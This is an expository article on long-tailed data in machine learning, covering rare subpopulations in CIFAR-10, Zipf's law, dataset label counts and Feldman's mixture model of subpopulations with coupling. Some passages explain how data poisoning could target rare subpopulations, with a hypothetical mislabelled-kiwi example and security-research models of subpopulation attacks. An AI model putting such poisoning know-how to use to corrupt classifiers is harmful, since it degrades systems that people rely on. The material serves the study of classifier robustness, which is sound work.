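# Long-tailed data as mixtures of subpopulations, and what rare subpopulations mean for the robustness of machine learning

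## Background: common examples, rare examples and why the difference matters

In machine learning, a dataset is long-tailed when a few kinds of example make up much of it and the rest consists of very many kinds that each appear only a handful of times. The common kinds are called the head and the rare ones the tail. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) traces the phrase to business, where Chris Anderson's book *The Long Tail* popularised it for firms that sell small numbers of each of many niche products and can earn as much from them in total as from their bestsellers. Large collections of images and text tend to be long-tailed too. A system trained on such data gets plenty of evidence about the common kinds but very little about any single rare kind. Its mistakes may therefore be concentrated in rare cases, and these may also be the easiest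 part of the data for someone to tamper with.

### Learning from examples

The simplest setting is classification. A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label, such as "bird". A learning algorithm produces a classifier from a training set, which is a list of inputs with their labels, usually by adjusting the function's parameters until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

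The interesting question is how the classifier does on inputs outside the training set. Its generalisation error is the probability that it gives the wrong label to a fresh random example. Write D for the distribution that produces pairs (x, y) of an input and its correct label, and f for the classifier. Then:

error(f) = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ], where (x, y) is a random draw from D

Nobody can compute this number, because D is unknown. The standard remedy is to keep some labelled examples out of training, as a test set, and count the classifier's mistakes on those. Even a fairly small test set gives a close estimate. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, calculate that if a classifier gets 90% of 2,000 test images right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from 88.6% to 91.3%. The error on the training set is not a reliable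 estimate, because the algorithm chose the classifier for doing well on that set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the classifier is already fixed when it is run on the test set, so measuring its error there is no harder than estimating an average.

All of this assumes that the training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, an assumption abbreviated as IID (independent and identically distributed).

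Generalisation error is also an average over D, so each kind of example counts in proportion to its frequency. If a kind makes up one example in a thousand, a classifier can get every instance of it wrong and lose only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

### One class, many birds

CIFAR-10, one of the most heavily used image datasets in machine learning, contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. They are divided into ten classes, such as "bird", with 6,000 photographs in each. Researchers train on 50,000 of the photographs and test on the other 10,000, with every class equally represented in both sets.

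Inside the classes it is another matter. The makers of CIFAR-10 picked their photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that came from typing some 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues matched each CIFAR-10 photograph to the noun that had fetched it. In the test set, which has 1,000 birds, their tally comes to about 85 cassowaries, 52 sparrows and 10 pictures filed under "apteryx", the kiwi. Ostriches appear under both their English and their Latin name and total about 119. With the emus and rheas added, flightless birds make up roughly a third of the class, which is hardly a fair sample of the world's birds. The 25 commonest nouns cover about 94% of the class, and the last 60 or so photographs fall under nouns rarer still. (These are search terms, not an ornithologist's identifications, and 84 of the pictures came in under plain "bird", so the species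 counts are rough.)

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) describes the class of bird pictures as a mixture of many species photographed from different angles and in different conditions, such as close up, in foliage or against the sky. Each combination of species, angle and conditions may form what Feldman calls a subpopulation, a set of examples similar enough that a learner tends to treat them alike. The frequency of a subpopulation is the probability that a random example belongs to it.

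Combinations get rare quickly because frequencies multiply. If kiwis are as common in the CIFAR-10 training set as in the test set, the training set contains about 50 of them. If, hypothetically, one kiwi in twenty stands on snow, only two or three of the 50,000 training photographs show a kiwi on snow. Unusual backgrounds cause enough trouble that researchers have built a benchmark around them, called Waterbirds. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes landbirds in front of water as unusual in that dataset. Collecting more pictures until every combination is equally common looks hopeless. Tang, Tao and colleagues point out in *Invariant Feature Learning for Generalized Long-Tailed Classification* (2022) that colour, texture, posture, lighting and context combine in more ways than anyone could balance.

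A kiwi on snow is a simplified example, however. Feldman warns that subpopulations need not match any category a human would name, since they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs. A network might treat a brown kiwi among dead leaves as closer to a toad among dead leaves than to an ostrich, and the keyword would not show this.

### Long tails and short ones

The share of the data that comes from rare kinds of example depends on how fast frequency falls off. If we rank the kinds from most to least common, then under a power law the i-th kind has a frequency proportional to 1/i^s, for some fixed exponent s. Zipf's law is the case s = 1, so the second kind is half as common as the first and the thousandth kind is a thousandth as common. Under Zipf's law with N kinds, the probability of the i-th kind is 1/i divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N.

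That sum grows roughly like the natural logarithm of N, so each tenfold range of ranks has about the same total weight. For example, the kinds ranked 1,000 to 10,000 add up to about as much as those ranked 100 to 1,000, because there are ten times as many of them and each is about a tenth as common.

When frequencies fall off in other ways, the rarest kinds make up almost none of the data. The table compares three distributions over 50,000 kinds, the number Feldman uses in his numerical illustration. The shares follow from the formulas by arithmetic.

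| How frequency falls with rank | Ranks 1–10 | Ranks 11–1,000 | Ranks 1,001–50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law, 1/i | 26% | 40% | 34% |
| Steeper power law, 1/i² | 94% | 6% | 0.06% |
| Each kind half as common as the one before | 99.9% | 0.1% | practically nothing |

Every row has 49,000 kinds below rank 1,000. In the lower two rows, a classifier could be wrong about all of them and its generalisation error would barely change. Under Zipf's law, it would be wrong on about a third of all examples. A long tail in the sense that matters here therefore requires rare kinds that are numerous and also carry substantial weight in total. Showing that the frequencies follow some power law is not enough, because 1/i² is also a power law and gives the rare kinds very little weight.

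Whether a subpopulation is rare also depends on the size of the training set. With n training examples, a subpopulation of frequency 1/n appears once on average. If 50,000 kinds follow Zipf's law and the training set has 50,000 examples, the kind with this frequency is at about rank 4,400, and the rarer kinds together make up about a fifth of the probability. Feldman's theory depends on how much of the probability lies in subpopulations with frequency near 1/n. These are common enough to appear again after training, but rare enough that the training set may well contain only one example of each.

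Real data need not follow any of these formulas exactly. Zhang and colleagues describe "long-tailed" data by three qualitative properties: there are very many rare classes, their sizes decline slowly, and their combined size is substantial compared with the head (60% or 20%, for example). The user chooses the cut-off, and there is no sharp border between a long-tailed dataset and one that is merely uneven.

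### Class imbalance, rarity within a class, and change of distribution

Zhang and colleagues define long-tailed data in terms of classes, so for them it is always class-imbalanced. This common usage can be confusing, because a dataset with balanced classes can still contain rare subpopulations. CIFAR-10, for example, has the same number of images in every class, but very few of its bird images show kiwis.

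Class imbalance means that some labels are more frequent than others, and it can occur with only two labels. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, only 15% of the training examples are labeled "blond", according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Anyone with the labels can detect the imbalance by counting them, and can correct for it by showing the algorithm examples from the smaller class more often or by giving more weight to mistakes on that class.

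Those corrections do not reach rare subpopulations within a class. Tang and colleagues show why with a short derivation. They split an image into class features c, which make a dove a dove in any picture, and attributes a, such as colour and background. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the image shows a dove as a product of three factors:

P(dove | c, a) = [ P(c | dove) / P(c) ] × [ P(a | dove, c) / P(a | c) ] × P(dove)

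The last factor is the frequency of the class, and balancing the classes corrects for it. The middle factor compares how common an attribute is among doves with how common it is among everything that shares the same class features. If brown feathers are rarer on doves than on other birds, and white feathers are more common, a brown dove gets lower confidence than a white dove. Raising P(dove) scales both confidences by the same factor, so the relative gap remains. The attributes are also usually unlabeled, so we can't count how often each one occurs.

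Researchers have long known about this problem, under several names. *Reducing Class Bias In Data-Balanced Datasets Through Hardness-Based Resampling* (2025) credits Holte and colleagues with first noticing that classes contain clusters of very different sizes and that the small ones, called small disjuncts, are harder to learn. Jo and Japkowicz later argued that class imbalance harms classifiers mainly by creating small disjuncts. If they were right, a dataset's label counts are at best an indirect guide to where its classifier will fail. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) notes that work on "minority subconcepts" and, in medical imaging, on "hidden stratification" deals with closely related problems.

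When the distribution of examples changes between training and use, the IID assumption fails. For example, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 might be used with cameras in a New Zealand kiwi reserve. Kiwis would go from one image in a thousand to most of the images, while the correct label for a kiwi would stay the same. This is subpopulation shift, which *Mind the GAP* defines as the same groups with different weights. *BREEDS* (2020) builds tests of a harsher change, in which training and use share a broad class but no subclasses. A classifier learns "wheeled vehicle" from snowploughs and unicycles, then has to recognise ambulances and fire engines.

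Rare subpopulations exist whether or not the distribution changes. If the distribution stays the same, a classifier that fails on kiwis loses a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy, but in the reserve the same classifier is nearly useless. The literature does not always separate rare subpopulations from distribution change. Researchers commonly test methods for long-tailed data on equal numbers of examples from every class, so *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) classifies long-tailed training under distribution change. *Change is Hard* (2023) lists class imbalance and attribute imbalance as separate types of subpopulation shift, and adds that real datasets often show several types at once.

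It is also hard to be sure that a distribution has stayed the same. Recht and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10 from the same source, following the original procedure and matching the keyword frequencies, but the accuracy of widely used models fell from about 93% to about 85%. The drop cannot be due to a different mix of, for example, cassowaries and kiwis, because the keyword frequencies matched. One possible explanation they offer is that the original test set contains two subpopulations, one of them easy, that the keywords don't distinguish.

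### Errors and openings

Rare examples are easy to mistake for mislabelled ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a photograph of a lobster partly hidden by a cluttered background with a photograph of a crab mislabelled "lobster". Both are unusual for their class, but only the lobster is worth learning from. Li and colleagues criticize existing theory because it tends to treat such cases alike. Ordinary datasets contain some wrong labels, and *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) allows for them in its basic setting, where the hope is that they are infrequent.

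Even without an attacker, a classifier could make mistakes on rare examples simply because it has so few to learn from. If the training set has three kiwis on snow and an annotator mislabels one, a third of the evidence is wrong, whereas one wrong label among some 400 cassowaries would make little difference. The same shortage could help somebody who wants the classifier to fail. Data poisoning means changing or adding training data to alter the trained model's behaviour. If an attacker added 60 photographs of kiwis labelled "frog", they would outnumber the original kiwis, while outnumbering the cassowaries would take more than 400. The attack would also be hard to detect from the test score, because the test set has only about ten kiwis among 10,000 images. A classifier that got all ten wrong would lose a tenth of a percentage point, the same as one that had never learned about kiwis. Outnumbering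 the original kiwis might not be enough for the attack to work, since the network has to apply the false label to kiwis outside the added photographs without also labelling emus as frogs.

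## How image and text datasets turn out to be long-tailed

The search terms behind CIFAR-10 describe one small dataset. To see whether long tails are common, researchers have counted objects, species, products, topics and words in much larger collections. Each count depends on how people defined the categories and which examples they kept, and these choices can make the tail considerably longer or shorter.

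### Objects and poses

Zhu, Anguelov and Ramanan (2014), in *Capturing long-tail distributions of object subcategories*, counted the labelled objects in SUN, a collection of photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes. They ranked roughly a thousand classes of object by number of examples. Windows and people are at the common end, while coffins and ziggurats are at the rare end. They then plotted the counts with both axes on a logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line, and took the result as a sign of a power law. In logarithms, a power law C/i^s becomes a straight line:

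log(frequency) = log C − s × log i

Zhu and colleagues also examined variation within two classes, "bus" and "person", using photographs from another standard dataset, PASCAL VOC. Annotators had marked landmark points on each object, such as a person's shoulders and knees. Which points are visible depends on the pose, the camera angle and what blocks the view. Zhu and colleagues counted each combination of visible points as one pattern. Buses had a few dozen patterns and people had hundreds. In both classes, a few patterns covered many photographs, while most were rare. Counting these patterns comes closer to counting subpopulations than counting classes does, but it may exaggerate the variety, because two people who differ only in a hidden ankle fall under different patterns even though a classifier may well treat them alike.

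### Species and everyday things

Van Horn and Perona (2017), in *The Devil is in the Tails*, found long tails in three collections: bird photographs from eBird users around the world, the street trees of Pasadena, and plants and animals from iNaturalist, a website where amateur naturalists post and identify what they have seen. In each, a few species are very frequent and most have only a few specimens. Van Horn and Perona summarised the nearly 3 million eBird images with two power laws joined at a break, with an exponent of about 0.35 for the most common species and 1.71 for the rest. Beyond the break, each tenfold range of species ranks holds only about a fifth as many images as the range before it, whereas under Zipf's law the ranges would hold equal numbers.

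A larger study, *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017), illustrates how much of a tail disappears when researchers turn raw data into a benchmark. The researchers started with an archive of 1.1 million observations, each with one or more photographs and an identification that the site's users had agreed on. The archive had 54,000 classes, mostly species, and over 19,000 of them had only one observation. Since a benchmark needs photographs for both training and testing, the researchers kept only classes with at least 20 observations from 20 different people. That left 5,089 classes, less than a tenth of the original number.

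Even after this pruning, the largest class has 435 times as many training images as the smallest. The ratio is 1.78 in the version of ImageNet that most image classifiers train on, and exactly 1 in some popular datasets of flowers and dogs. The makers of these datasets collected about the same number of pictures for each class, so counting the labels would not reveal the long tail of species.

iNaturalist has its own slant. People photograph what is pretty, slow and close to a path, so a scarce orchid may well have more pictures than a common moss. The archive also has 1.6 million images for its 1.1 million observations, which means that some organisms appear in several photographs taken within moments of each other. Counting observations avoids this.

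The most careful count of everyday objects comes from the LVIS dataset (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019). Annotators revisited each photograph, each time marking an object of a kind not yet marked there, until three visits had added nothing. The first 5,000 photographs contained 977 categories, with a median of nine instances each. Additional photographs kept revealing new categories, though at a slowing rate. In version 1.0, 337 of the 1,203 categories appear in ten or fewer of the roughly 100,000 training images (*MosaicFusion*, 2023).

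The procedure cut this distribution at both ends. Annotators chose names from a fixed list of 1,723, and a category was kept for a photograph only if two of them had independently spotted it there. At the halfway release, Gupta and colleagues removed about 18% of the categories they reviewed because the examples did not look consistent. At the common end, they limited each category's fully annotated images to 1% of the total, because people alone make up 30% of the objects in COCO, the source of the photographs. The real distribution in those photographs is therefore steeper at the top than the LVIS counts, and its tail is probably longer. Other benchmarks cut more of the tail. ADE20K, for example, has about 3,000 named objects and regions, but its benchmark for outlining objects tests only the 100 most frequent.

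### Labels by the hundred thousand

Extreme classification is the task of choosing the few labels that apply to an item from a list of tens of thousands or even millions. The labels may be Wikipedia categories for an article, or products to recommend to somebody viewing another product. In the recommendation dataset Amazon-670K, only 100,000 of the 670,000 product labels have more than five training examples, as Babbar and Schölkopf report in *DiSMEC* (2016). In a Wikipedia dataset with 325,000 labels, more than half the labels have fewer than ten training examples, according to *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* (2020). *ASTRA* (2024) compares a public benchmark with a private dataset of search queries and advertisers' phrases, and the two have similar heads and tails.

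Some long-tailed datasets are dominated by a small share of their labels, while others consist almost entirely of rare ones. In *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) calculated the fraction of labels needed to cover 80% of all label assignments. For AmazonCat-13K, which sorts products into 13,000 categories, it is 4.8%, and the most common category applies to almost a quarter of the products. For Amazon-670K it is 54%, and even the most common label has only about 1,800 examples among 490,000 items.

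Counts of this kind also miss correct labels that nobody entered. Wikipedia has about 500,000 categories, and Schultheis and colleagues estimate that checking all of them for a single article, at one second each, would take almost six days. The categories on an article are usually right, but many others that would fit are missing. If editors enter a fraction p of the correct assignments of a category, then:

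recorded frequency = p × true frequency

Jain and colleagues proposed a formula in which p is smaller for rare labels. They calibrated it on Wikipedia by assuming that an article in a narrow category also belongs in all the broader categories above it, and checking how often those were missing. With their Wikipedia settings and 1.8 million articles, the formula implies that a category with one recorded article should have about 14, while a category with 1,000 should have about 1,500, which would make the tail much heavier than it looks. Schultheis and colleagues doubt the formula because nobody can estimate its settings reliably for a new dataset, and because precision scores corrected with it can exceed 300%. Rare categories are probably undercounted, but the factor of 14 is unreliable.

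### Words, topics and languages

Word frequencies in English are extremely unequal. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* cites a calculation that 0.3% of the different words in English make up half of all the words in use. *The brevity law as a scaling law* (2019) uses more than 40,000 English books from Project Gutenberg, which contain 2.0 billion words of running text and 2.27 million different strings. It excludes strings that occur fewer than ten times, contain anything other than the letters a to z, or are longer than 20 letters. The remaining 391,529 strings cover 99.7% of the text. Many of the excluded strings are presumably misprints and scraps, and only three of the frequent strings that were too long were real English words.

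The choice of unit affects the result here too. "Kiwi" and "kiwis" are two word forms but one dictionary word, or lemma. In *Zipf's Law for Word Frequencies*, Corral, Boleda and Ferrer-i-Cancho (2015) counted both word forms and lemmas in long literary texts in four languages. Both counts followed power laws over several orders of magnitude, though the exponent differed between them for a few texts. Phrases may fit Zipf's law better than single words do, according to research reviewed in *Zipf's law in China's local government work reports*.

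To measure how often each topic appears in a text dataset, someone must first assign the documents to subjects. *AstroConcepts* (2026) is a collection of astrophysics texts labelled with about 1,860 concepts. About three quarters of the concepts are used fewer than 50 times each, and together they account for a fifth of all uses. *Long-tailed Extreme Multi-label Text Classification with Generated Pseudo Label Descriptions* (2022) gives counts for three older text collections, covering European law, Wikipedia and Amazon products. The share of labels with fewer than ten training documents ranges from about 30% to more than 85% across the three.

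The web text behind large language models has no such labels. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of this text, English is by far the largest language, a few others make up several per cent each, and most of the world's languages are nearly absent. These figures come from programs that classify each page by language, and the results can be badly wrong for rare languages. If 40% of pages were in English, one page in 100,000 were in Faroese, and the program misclassified one English page in 10,000 as Faroese, the Faroese count would include four English pages for every page actually in Faroese. Programs that classify pages by topic have the same problem.

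If a training dataset is public, search tools can count exactly how often any string appears in it. One common method is to index every position in the text and sort the positions alphabetically by the words that start there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the tool only has to find the first and the last. Because the tool matches spelling, a count for "kiwi" combines the bird, the fruit and New Zealanders, and misses pages that call the bird only "apteryx". Some researchers therefore count concepts in captions or named entities in text instead.

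Duplicates also distort these counts. If 1,000 websites carry the same article about an ostrich, the count of documents about ostriches rises by 1,000, but a model learns little more from all of them than from one. People copy popular material more than obscure material, so duplicates tend to inflate the head of the distribution and make everything else look rarer than it is.

### How much weight the rare kinds hold

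The table compares how many kinds are rare with how much of the data they make up together. The percentages are calculated from the published counts. The cut-off for "rare" varies between rows, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Collection | What counts as rare | Share of all kinds | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in Project Gutenberg's English books | fewer than 10 occurrences, or an odd string | 83% | 0.3% |
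| Species and other classes in the iNaturalist archive | a single observation | 35% | 1.7% |
| Swiss plant species on iNaturalist | fewer than 10 photographs | 59% | 7% |
| Astrophysics concepts | fewer than 50 uses | 76% | 20% |
| Delicious-200K, tags on web pages | all but the commonest 4% | 96% | 20% |
| Amazon-670K, recommended products | all but the commonest 54% | 46% | 20% |

The Swiss plants come from *Digital Taxonomist* (2021), where the filter for reliable results removed well over half the species but only 7% of the photographs. A researcher who applies such a filter loses little data and may not notice that most of the species are gone.

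In the first row, the rare kinds are numerous but make up almost none of the data. A program that got all 1.9 million of those strings wrong would make three mistakes in a thousand words. Classes with a single observation in iNaturalist also make up little of the data. In the lower three rows, the rarer kinds make up a fifth of the data, so a classifier that ignored them could misclassify up to a fifth of the examples.

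### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Much of this literature describes its counts as power laws, often because the points look straight on logarithmic axes. Statisticians have long objected that other distributions look almost as straight. The usual rival is the lognormal, in which the logarithms of the frequencies follow a bell curve. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of those logarithms, the density of kinds at frequency x has this slope on logarithmic axes:

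slope = −1 − (ln x − μ) / σ²

On a log-log plot, a power law has a constant slope. The slope of a lognormal with σ = 3 changes by only about 0.26 each time x grows tenfold, which is easy to miss among scattered points.

We might also expect the frequencies of subpopulations within a class to be roughly lognormal. If species, angle, lighting and background vary independently, the frequency of a combination is the product of their frequencies, so its logarithm is a sum, and sums of many independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. This is only a loose argument, since real attributes are not independent. Still, even if class frequencies follow a power law, the frequencies of subpopulations within each class may not.

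*The brevity law as a scaling law* uses a stricter test than judging the fit by eye. It chooses the power-law exponent that makes the data most probable, then measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. It then simulates 1,000 datasets from the fitted law and rejects the fit if fewer than 20% of them show a gap at least as large. Passing this test does not rule out a lognormal. Doing so requires fitting both distributions and comparing how probable each makes the data.

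Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2015), in *Large-scale analysis of Zipf's law in English texts*, tested three versions of Zipf's law on more than 30,000 English texts. The most successful version, a pure power law with the exponent as its only parameter, fitted more than 40% of the texts at the 0.05 level. They call this remarkable, and it is for such a simple formula, but it still failed on more than half of the texts. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* notes that the law is consistently inaccurate for both the most and the least frequent words, and that the most frequent words occur less often than it predicts. Other researchers use different exponents for common and rare words, much as Van Horn and Perona did for birds.

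The astrophysics concepts show that a fitted line can misrepresent how much of the data common and rare concepts make up, so cumulative counts are a better guide than the exponent. *AstroConcepts* reports an exponent of 1.50 with an R² of 0.825, meaning that the line accounts for 82.5% of the variation. If the concepts followed that power law, the 16 or so most common would make up about 83% of all uses, but they make up 13%. The 1,418 rarest would make up about 2%, but they make up 20%. This is probably because the fit counts every concept equally, so the many rare concepts determine the line, while the few common ones, whose share the formula greatly overestimates, barely affect it.

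Only some of the later conclusions depend on the exact curve. Feldman's main theorem applies to any list of frequencies with enough weight near 1/n, but the numbers in his worked example assume Zipf's law and would be different for the eBird curve. Extrapolating to kinds too rare to have appeared, such as predicting how many new kinds the next million photographs will contain, also requires the right curve, because that part of it can't be checked against the data. The claim that classifiers do worse on groups with few examples doesn't depend on the curve and can be tested group by group.

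### From labelled categories to subpopulations

All of these counts are of things that people have named or marked: species, objects, tags, words and landmark points. Nobody has a list of the subpopulations in Feldman's theory. He supports the claim that they are long-tailed too with the bus and person patterns and with the fine-grained labels of extreme classification, which would be subpopulations if the labels were broader.

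Zhu and colleagues came closer to observing subpopulations directly. For each class they trained thousands of small detectors, each on a cluster made up of one photograph and the 50 to 1,600 examples most similar to it. They then selected the 50 detectors that together recognised the class best. The procedure did not require a long tail, but the selected clusters varied greatly in size, and so did the number of objects each detector found in new photographs. The bus clusters corresponded to viewpoints, and the person clusters to poses, partly hidden bodies, and people with horses or bicycles. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, rose from 28.1% with six detectors per class to 35.7%, so the finer division improved detection. But the clusters overlap, their sizes come from six preset values, and the detectors are much simpler than a modern neural network, so the sizes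 cannot be treated as the mixture weights of subpopulations in a current system.

The difference between labels and subpopulations is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues distinguish imbalance between classes from unusual examples within a class, but they classify Feldman's theory under class imbalance even though Feldman defines the mixture within each class.

Label counts understate the tail if every subpopulation lies inside one labelled category. Splitting a species with 400 photographs by sex, age, season and camera angle can only produce smaller groups, so some of the data moves from common subpopulations to rare ones. But a network may also group photographs across labels, for example small brown birds of a dozen species that look the same at a distance. A species with three photographs might then belong to a subpopulation with thousands, and its label count would greatly overstate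 how rare it is for the network.

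## Modelling a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations

In 2019, Feldman proposed a model, published in 2020, of how a dataset with a long tail of subpopulations might arise. The model can be used to work out how well any learner could do on such a dataset, even without a list of the subpopulations in a real one. Most of the model describes the data, and one condition describes the learner.

### The mixture

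Suppose there are N subpopulations. Subpopulation i has its own distribution over inputs, M_i, which for kiwis on snow would give the probability of each possible photograph of a kiwi on snow. It also has a mixture weight α_i, which is its frequency. The probability of an input x under the whole distribution M is then:

M(x) = α_1 M_1(x) + α_2 M_2(x) + … + α_N M_N(x), where the weights add up to 1

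To produce an example, we pick a subpopulation at random according to the weights and then pick an input from it. Feldman assumes that no input belongs to two subpopulations and that all inputs in a subpopulation have the same label. Every photograph of a kiwi on snow is labelled "bird", for example, so the correct labelling of all possible photographs is a table with N entries, one for each subpopulation.

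The learner doesn't know this table in advance. The model draws the table from a distribution called the label prior, which can make similar subpopulations likely to share a label. A learner that has seen emus can then make a good guess at the label for rheas. In the extreme case where every entry is an independent coin toss, examples of emus don't help with rheas.

### Where the weights come from

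A learner that knew every weight could safely ignore the rarest subpopulations. To rule this out, Feldman makes the weights random too. The model starts from a list of possible frequencies π_1, …, π_N, such as the frequencies given by Zipf's law. For each subpopulation it draws a number p_i from the list, with every entry equally likely and every draw independent. It then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1:

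α_i = p_i / (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_N)

The list of frequencies fixes the shape of the tail but not which subpopulations are in it. Shuffling the list would be a simpler way to do this. Because each subpopulation's frequency is instead drawn independently, an entry can come up more than once or not at all. Under Zipf's law with 50,000 subpopulations, the top frequency is about 9%. In a full set of draws, it has a 37% chance of being missing and a 26% chance of coming up at least twice. The total before rescaling is still usually within about 11% of 1, so rescaling changes the frequencies little.

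Independent draws make it easy to calculate what the learner can infer about a subpopulation's frequency, because this depends only on how many of the n training examples came from that subpopulation.

One of Feldman's examples shows how little a learner can tell about a subpopulation's frequency from a single data point. For a training set of 1,000, the list contains 500 frequencies of one in a thousand and 500,000 frequencies of one in a million, so each kind has half the total probability. On average, about 184 of the more common subpopulations and about 500 of the very rare ones appear exactly once. When a subpopulation appears once, the learner can infer a 27% chance that it is one of the more common ones, and nothing else in the data can improve that estimate.

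Singletons can also occur without a long tail. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) generate their weights by the same process and consider a list with only one entry, which makes all subpopulations equally common. If there are as many subpopulations as training examples, about 37% of the examples are still singletons by chance.

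### Subpopulation coupling

A photograph almost never recurs exactly, so, as Feldman points out, one could change all of a classifier's answers on its training images and barely affect its generalisation error. Fitting an example can affect generalisation only if the classifier's prediction on it is correlated with its predictions on similar inputs.

The model therefore needs a condition on the learner. Training usually involves chance, for example in the starting parameters, so the same training set can produce different classifiers h. Let x be a training example from a subpopulation with ℓ examples in the training set, and let x′ be a fresh random input from the same subpopulation. The learner has coupling λ_ℓ if, for every such x:

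TV( h(x), h(x′) ) ≤ 1 − λ_ℓ

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of labels. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no label in common. Suppose the training set contains one kiwi on snow, and 90% of training runs produce a classifier that labels it "bird". Averaged over the same runs, 70% of fresh kiwis on snow are labelled "bird". In both cases, every other label is "frog". The distance is then 0.2, so λ_1 can be at most 0.8.

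The condition applies only to subpopulations that appear in the training set. It doesn't require correct predictions, so a learner that gives every input the same label is perfectly coupled. Here λ_1 measures how far the learner's treatment of a singleton carries over to the rest of its subpopulation, and Feldman's theorem multiplies the added error from not fitting singletons by λ_1.

### Nearest neighbours and linear classifiers

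Coupling is easiest to see in the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new input the label of the closest training example. Suppose any two kiwis on snow are closer to each other than either is to anything else. One training example then determines the label of every kiwi on snow, and λ is 1. If the example is the nearest neighbour of only 70% of its subpopulation, λ_1 is at least 0.7.

Linear classifiers need stronger conditions. A linear classifier takes the dot product of an input vector of d numbers and a weight vector w, then classifies the input by the sign of the result. Large-margin training looks for a w that keeps the training examples far from the decision boundary. Feldman assumes that any two examples from the same subpopulation point in similar directions, with the cosine of the angle between them at least τ. He also assumes that each example is nearly perpendicular to any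 vector built by adding up examples from other subpopulations, with a cosine of at most θ.

To see why this produces coupling, take a singleton x on the positive side, and scale all inputs to length 1. Since w is a combination of the training examples, we can split it into a multiple of x and a remainder v that comes from the other subpopulations. The score of a fresh input x′ from the same subpopulation as x is then:

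w · x′ = a (x · x′) + v · x′

Because x is nearly perpendicular to v, x can be far from the boundary only if a is large. Because x′ is also nearly perpendicular to v, the first term determines the sign. Feldman's theorem requires θ to be τ²/(8√n), which is about 0.00014 for τ = 1/2 and 50,000 training examples. The first term is then at least about 0.00021 and the second is no larger than about 0.00014, so x′ falls narrowly on the same side of the boundary as x.

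These conditions are very demanding. Feldman notes that they can hold only if d is larger than n. For round clusters with randomly placed centres, he shows that a d of roughly n² is enough, which for 50,000 examples means about 2.5 billion numbers per input. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and the last layer of an image network usually has a few thousand at most. The theorem shows that coupling can arise without anyone telling the learner what the subpopulations are, but it doesn't cover the linear layer at the end of an ordinary image classifier.

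### Deep networks

Coupling is an assumption for deep networks in general. Feldman argues for it by analogy with nearest-neighbour rules and linear classifiers, both of which can be coupled, because a network behaves partly like each of them in the representation computed by its last hidden layer.

There is also some direct evidence. In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found pairs of similar-looking images, one from the training set and one from the test set, where removing the training image sharply reduced accuracy on the test image. Coupling predicts this for singletons, but the experiments show only that such pairs exist, not that most rare subpopulations behave this way.

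According to *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that certain shallow, wide networks give every point in a cluster the same label if training stops early and not too many training labels are wrong. The networks in use today are much deeper, and their data doesn't fall into neat clusters.

### The noisy version used in security research

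To study attackers who tamper with training data, Jagielski and colleagues use a simpler model, the noisy k-subpopulation mixture. It has k disjoint components with unknown weights, which are not drawn from a list of frequencies. Each label is 0 or 1, and an example from component i has label 1 with probability p_i.

Jagielski and colleagues give their learner more help than Feldman gives his. It is given the component of each input and only has to assign one label to each component. They call the learner locally dependent if the label it assigns to a component depends only on the labels of training examples from that component. A locally dependent learner that also minimises its training errors takes a majority vote within each component. If 90% of a component has label 1, the learner will be wrong on the other 10% even after a million examples.

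Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *Fragile Giants*, combine this mixture with Feldman's coupling. (This is not the Gupta of the LVIS dataset.) They write the condition as a distance:

TV( h(x), h(x′) ) ≤ δ

Their δ corresponds to 1 − λ, so a small δ means strong coupling. They use the same δ for every subpopulation, regardless of how many training examples it has. Feldman instead uses δ for a small probability that one of his conditions fails.

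Setting δ to 0 doesn't quite recover the locally dependent learner of Jagielski and colleagues, although Gupta and colleagues say it does. One counterexample is a learner that gives every input the most common label in the whole training set. Its predictions within each component agree perfectly, so δ is 0, but they depend on labels from every component. Flipping the labels of a small component would usually not change the prediction there. The main theorem in *Fragile Giants* largely avoids the problem because it also assumes that the learner minimises its training errors, which forces a majority vote within each component.

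### How realistic are the assumptions?

**Disjoint components.** Real subpopulations often overlap. A kiwi in patchy snow might belong with the kiwis on snow or with the kiwis among leaves, and the bell-shaped clusters that statisticians often use overlap everywhere. Feldman shows that a small overlap does little harm, because the shared inputs can be reassigned to one component or the other. But the reassignment must leave nearly all possible training sets unchanged, which is stricter than leaving nearly all examples unchanged. The chance of any change in a training set of 50,000 stays below 1% if fewer than one example in 5 million falls in the overlap, which is a strict condition for photographs. For larger overlaps, Feldman offers only an informal argument that seeing one example from a subpopulation still raises the estimate of its frequency.

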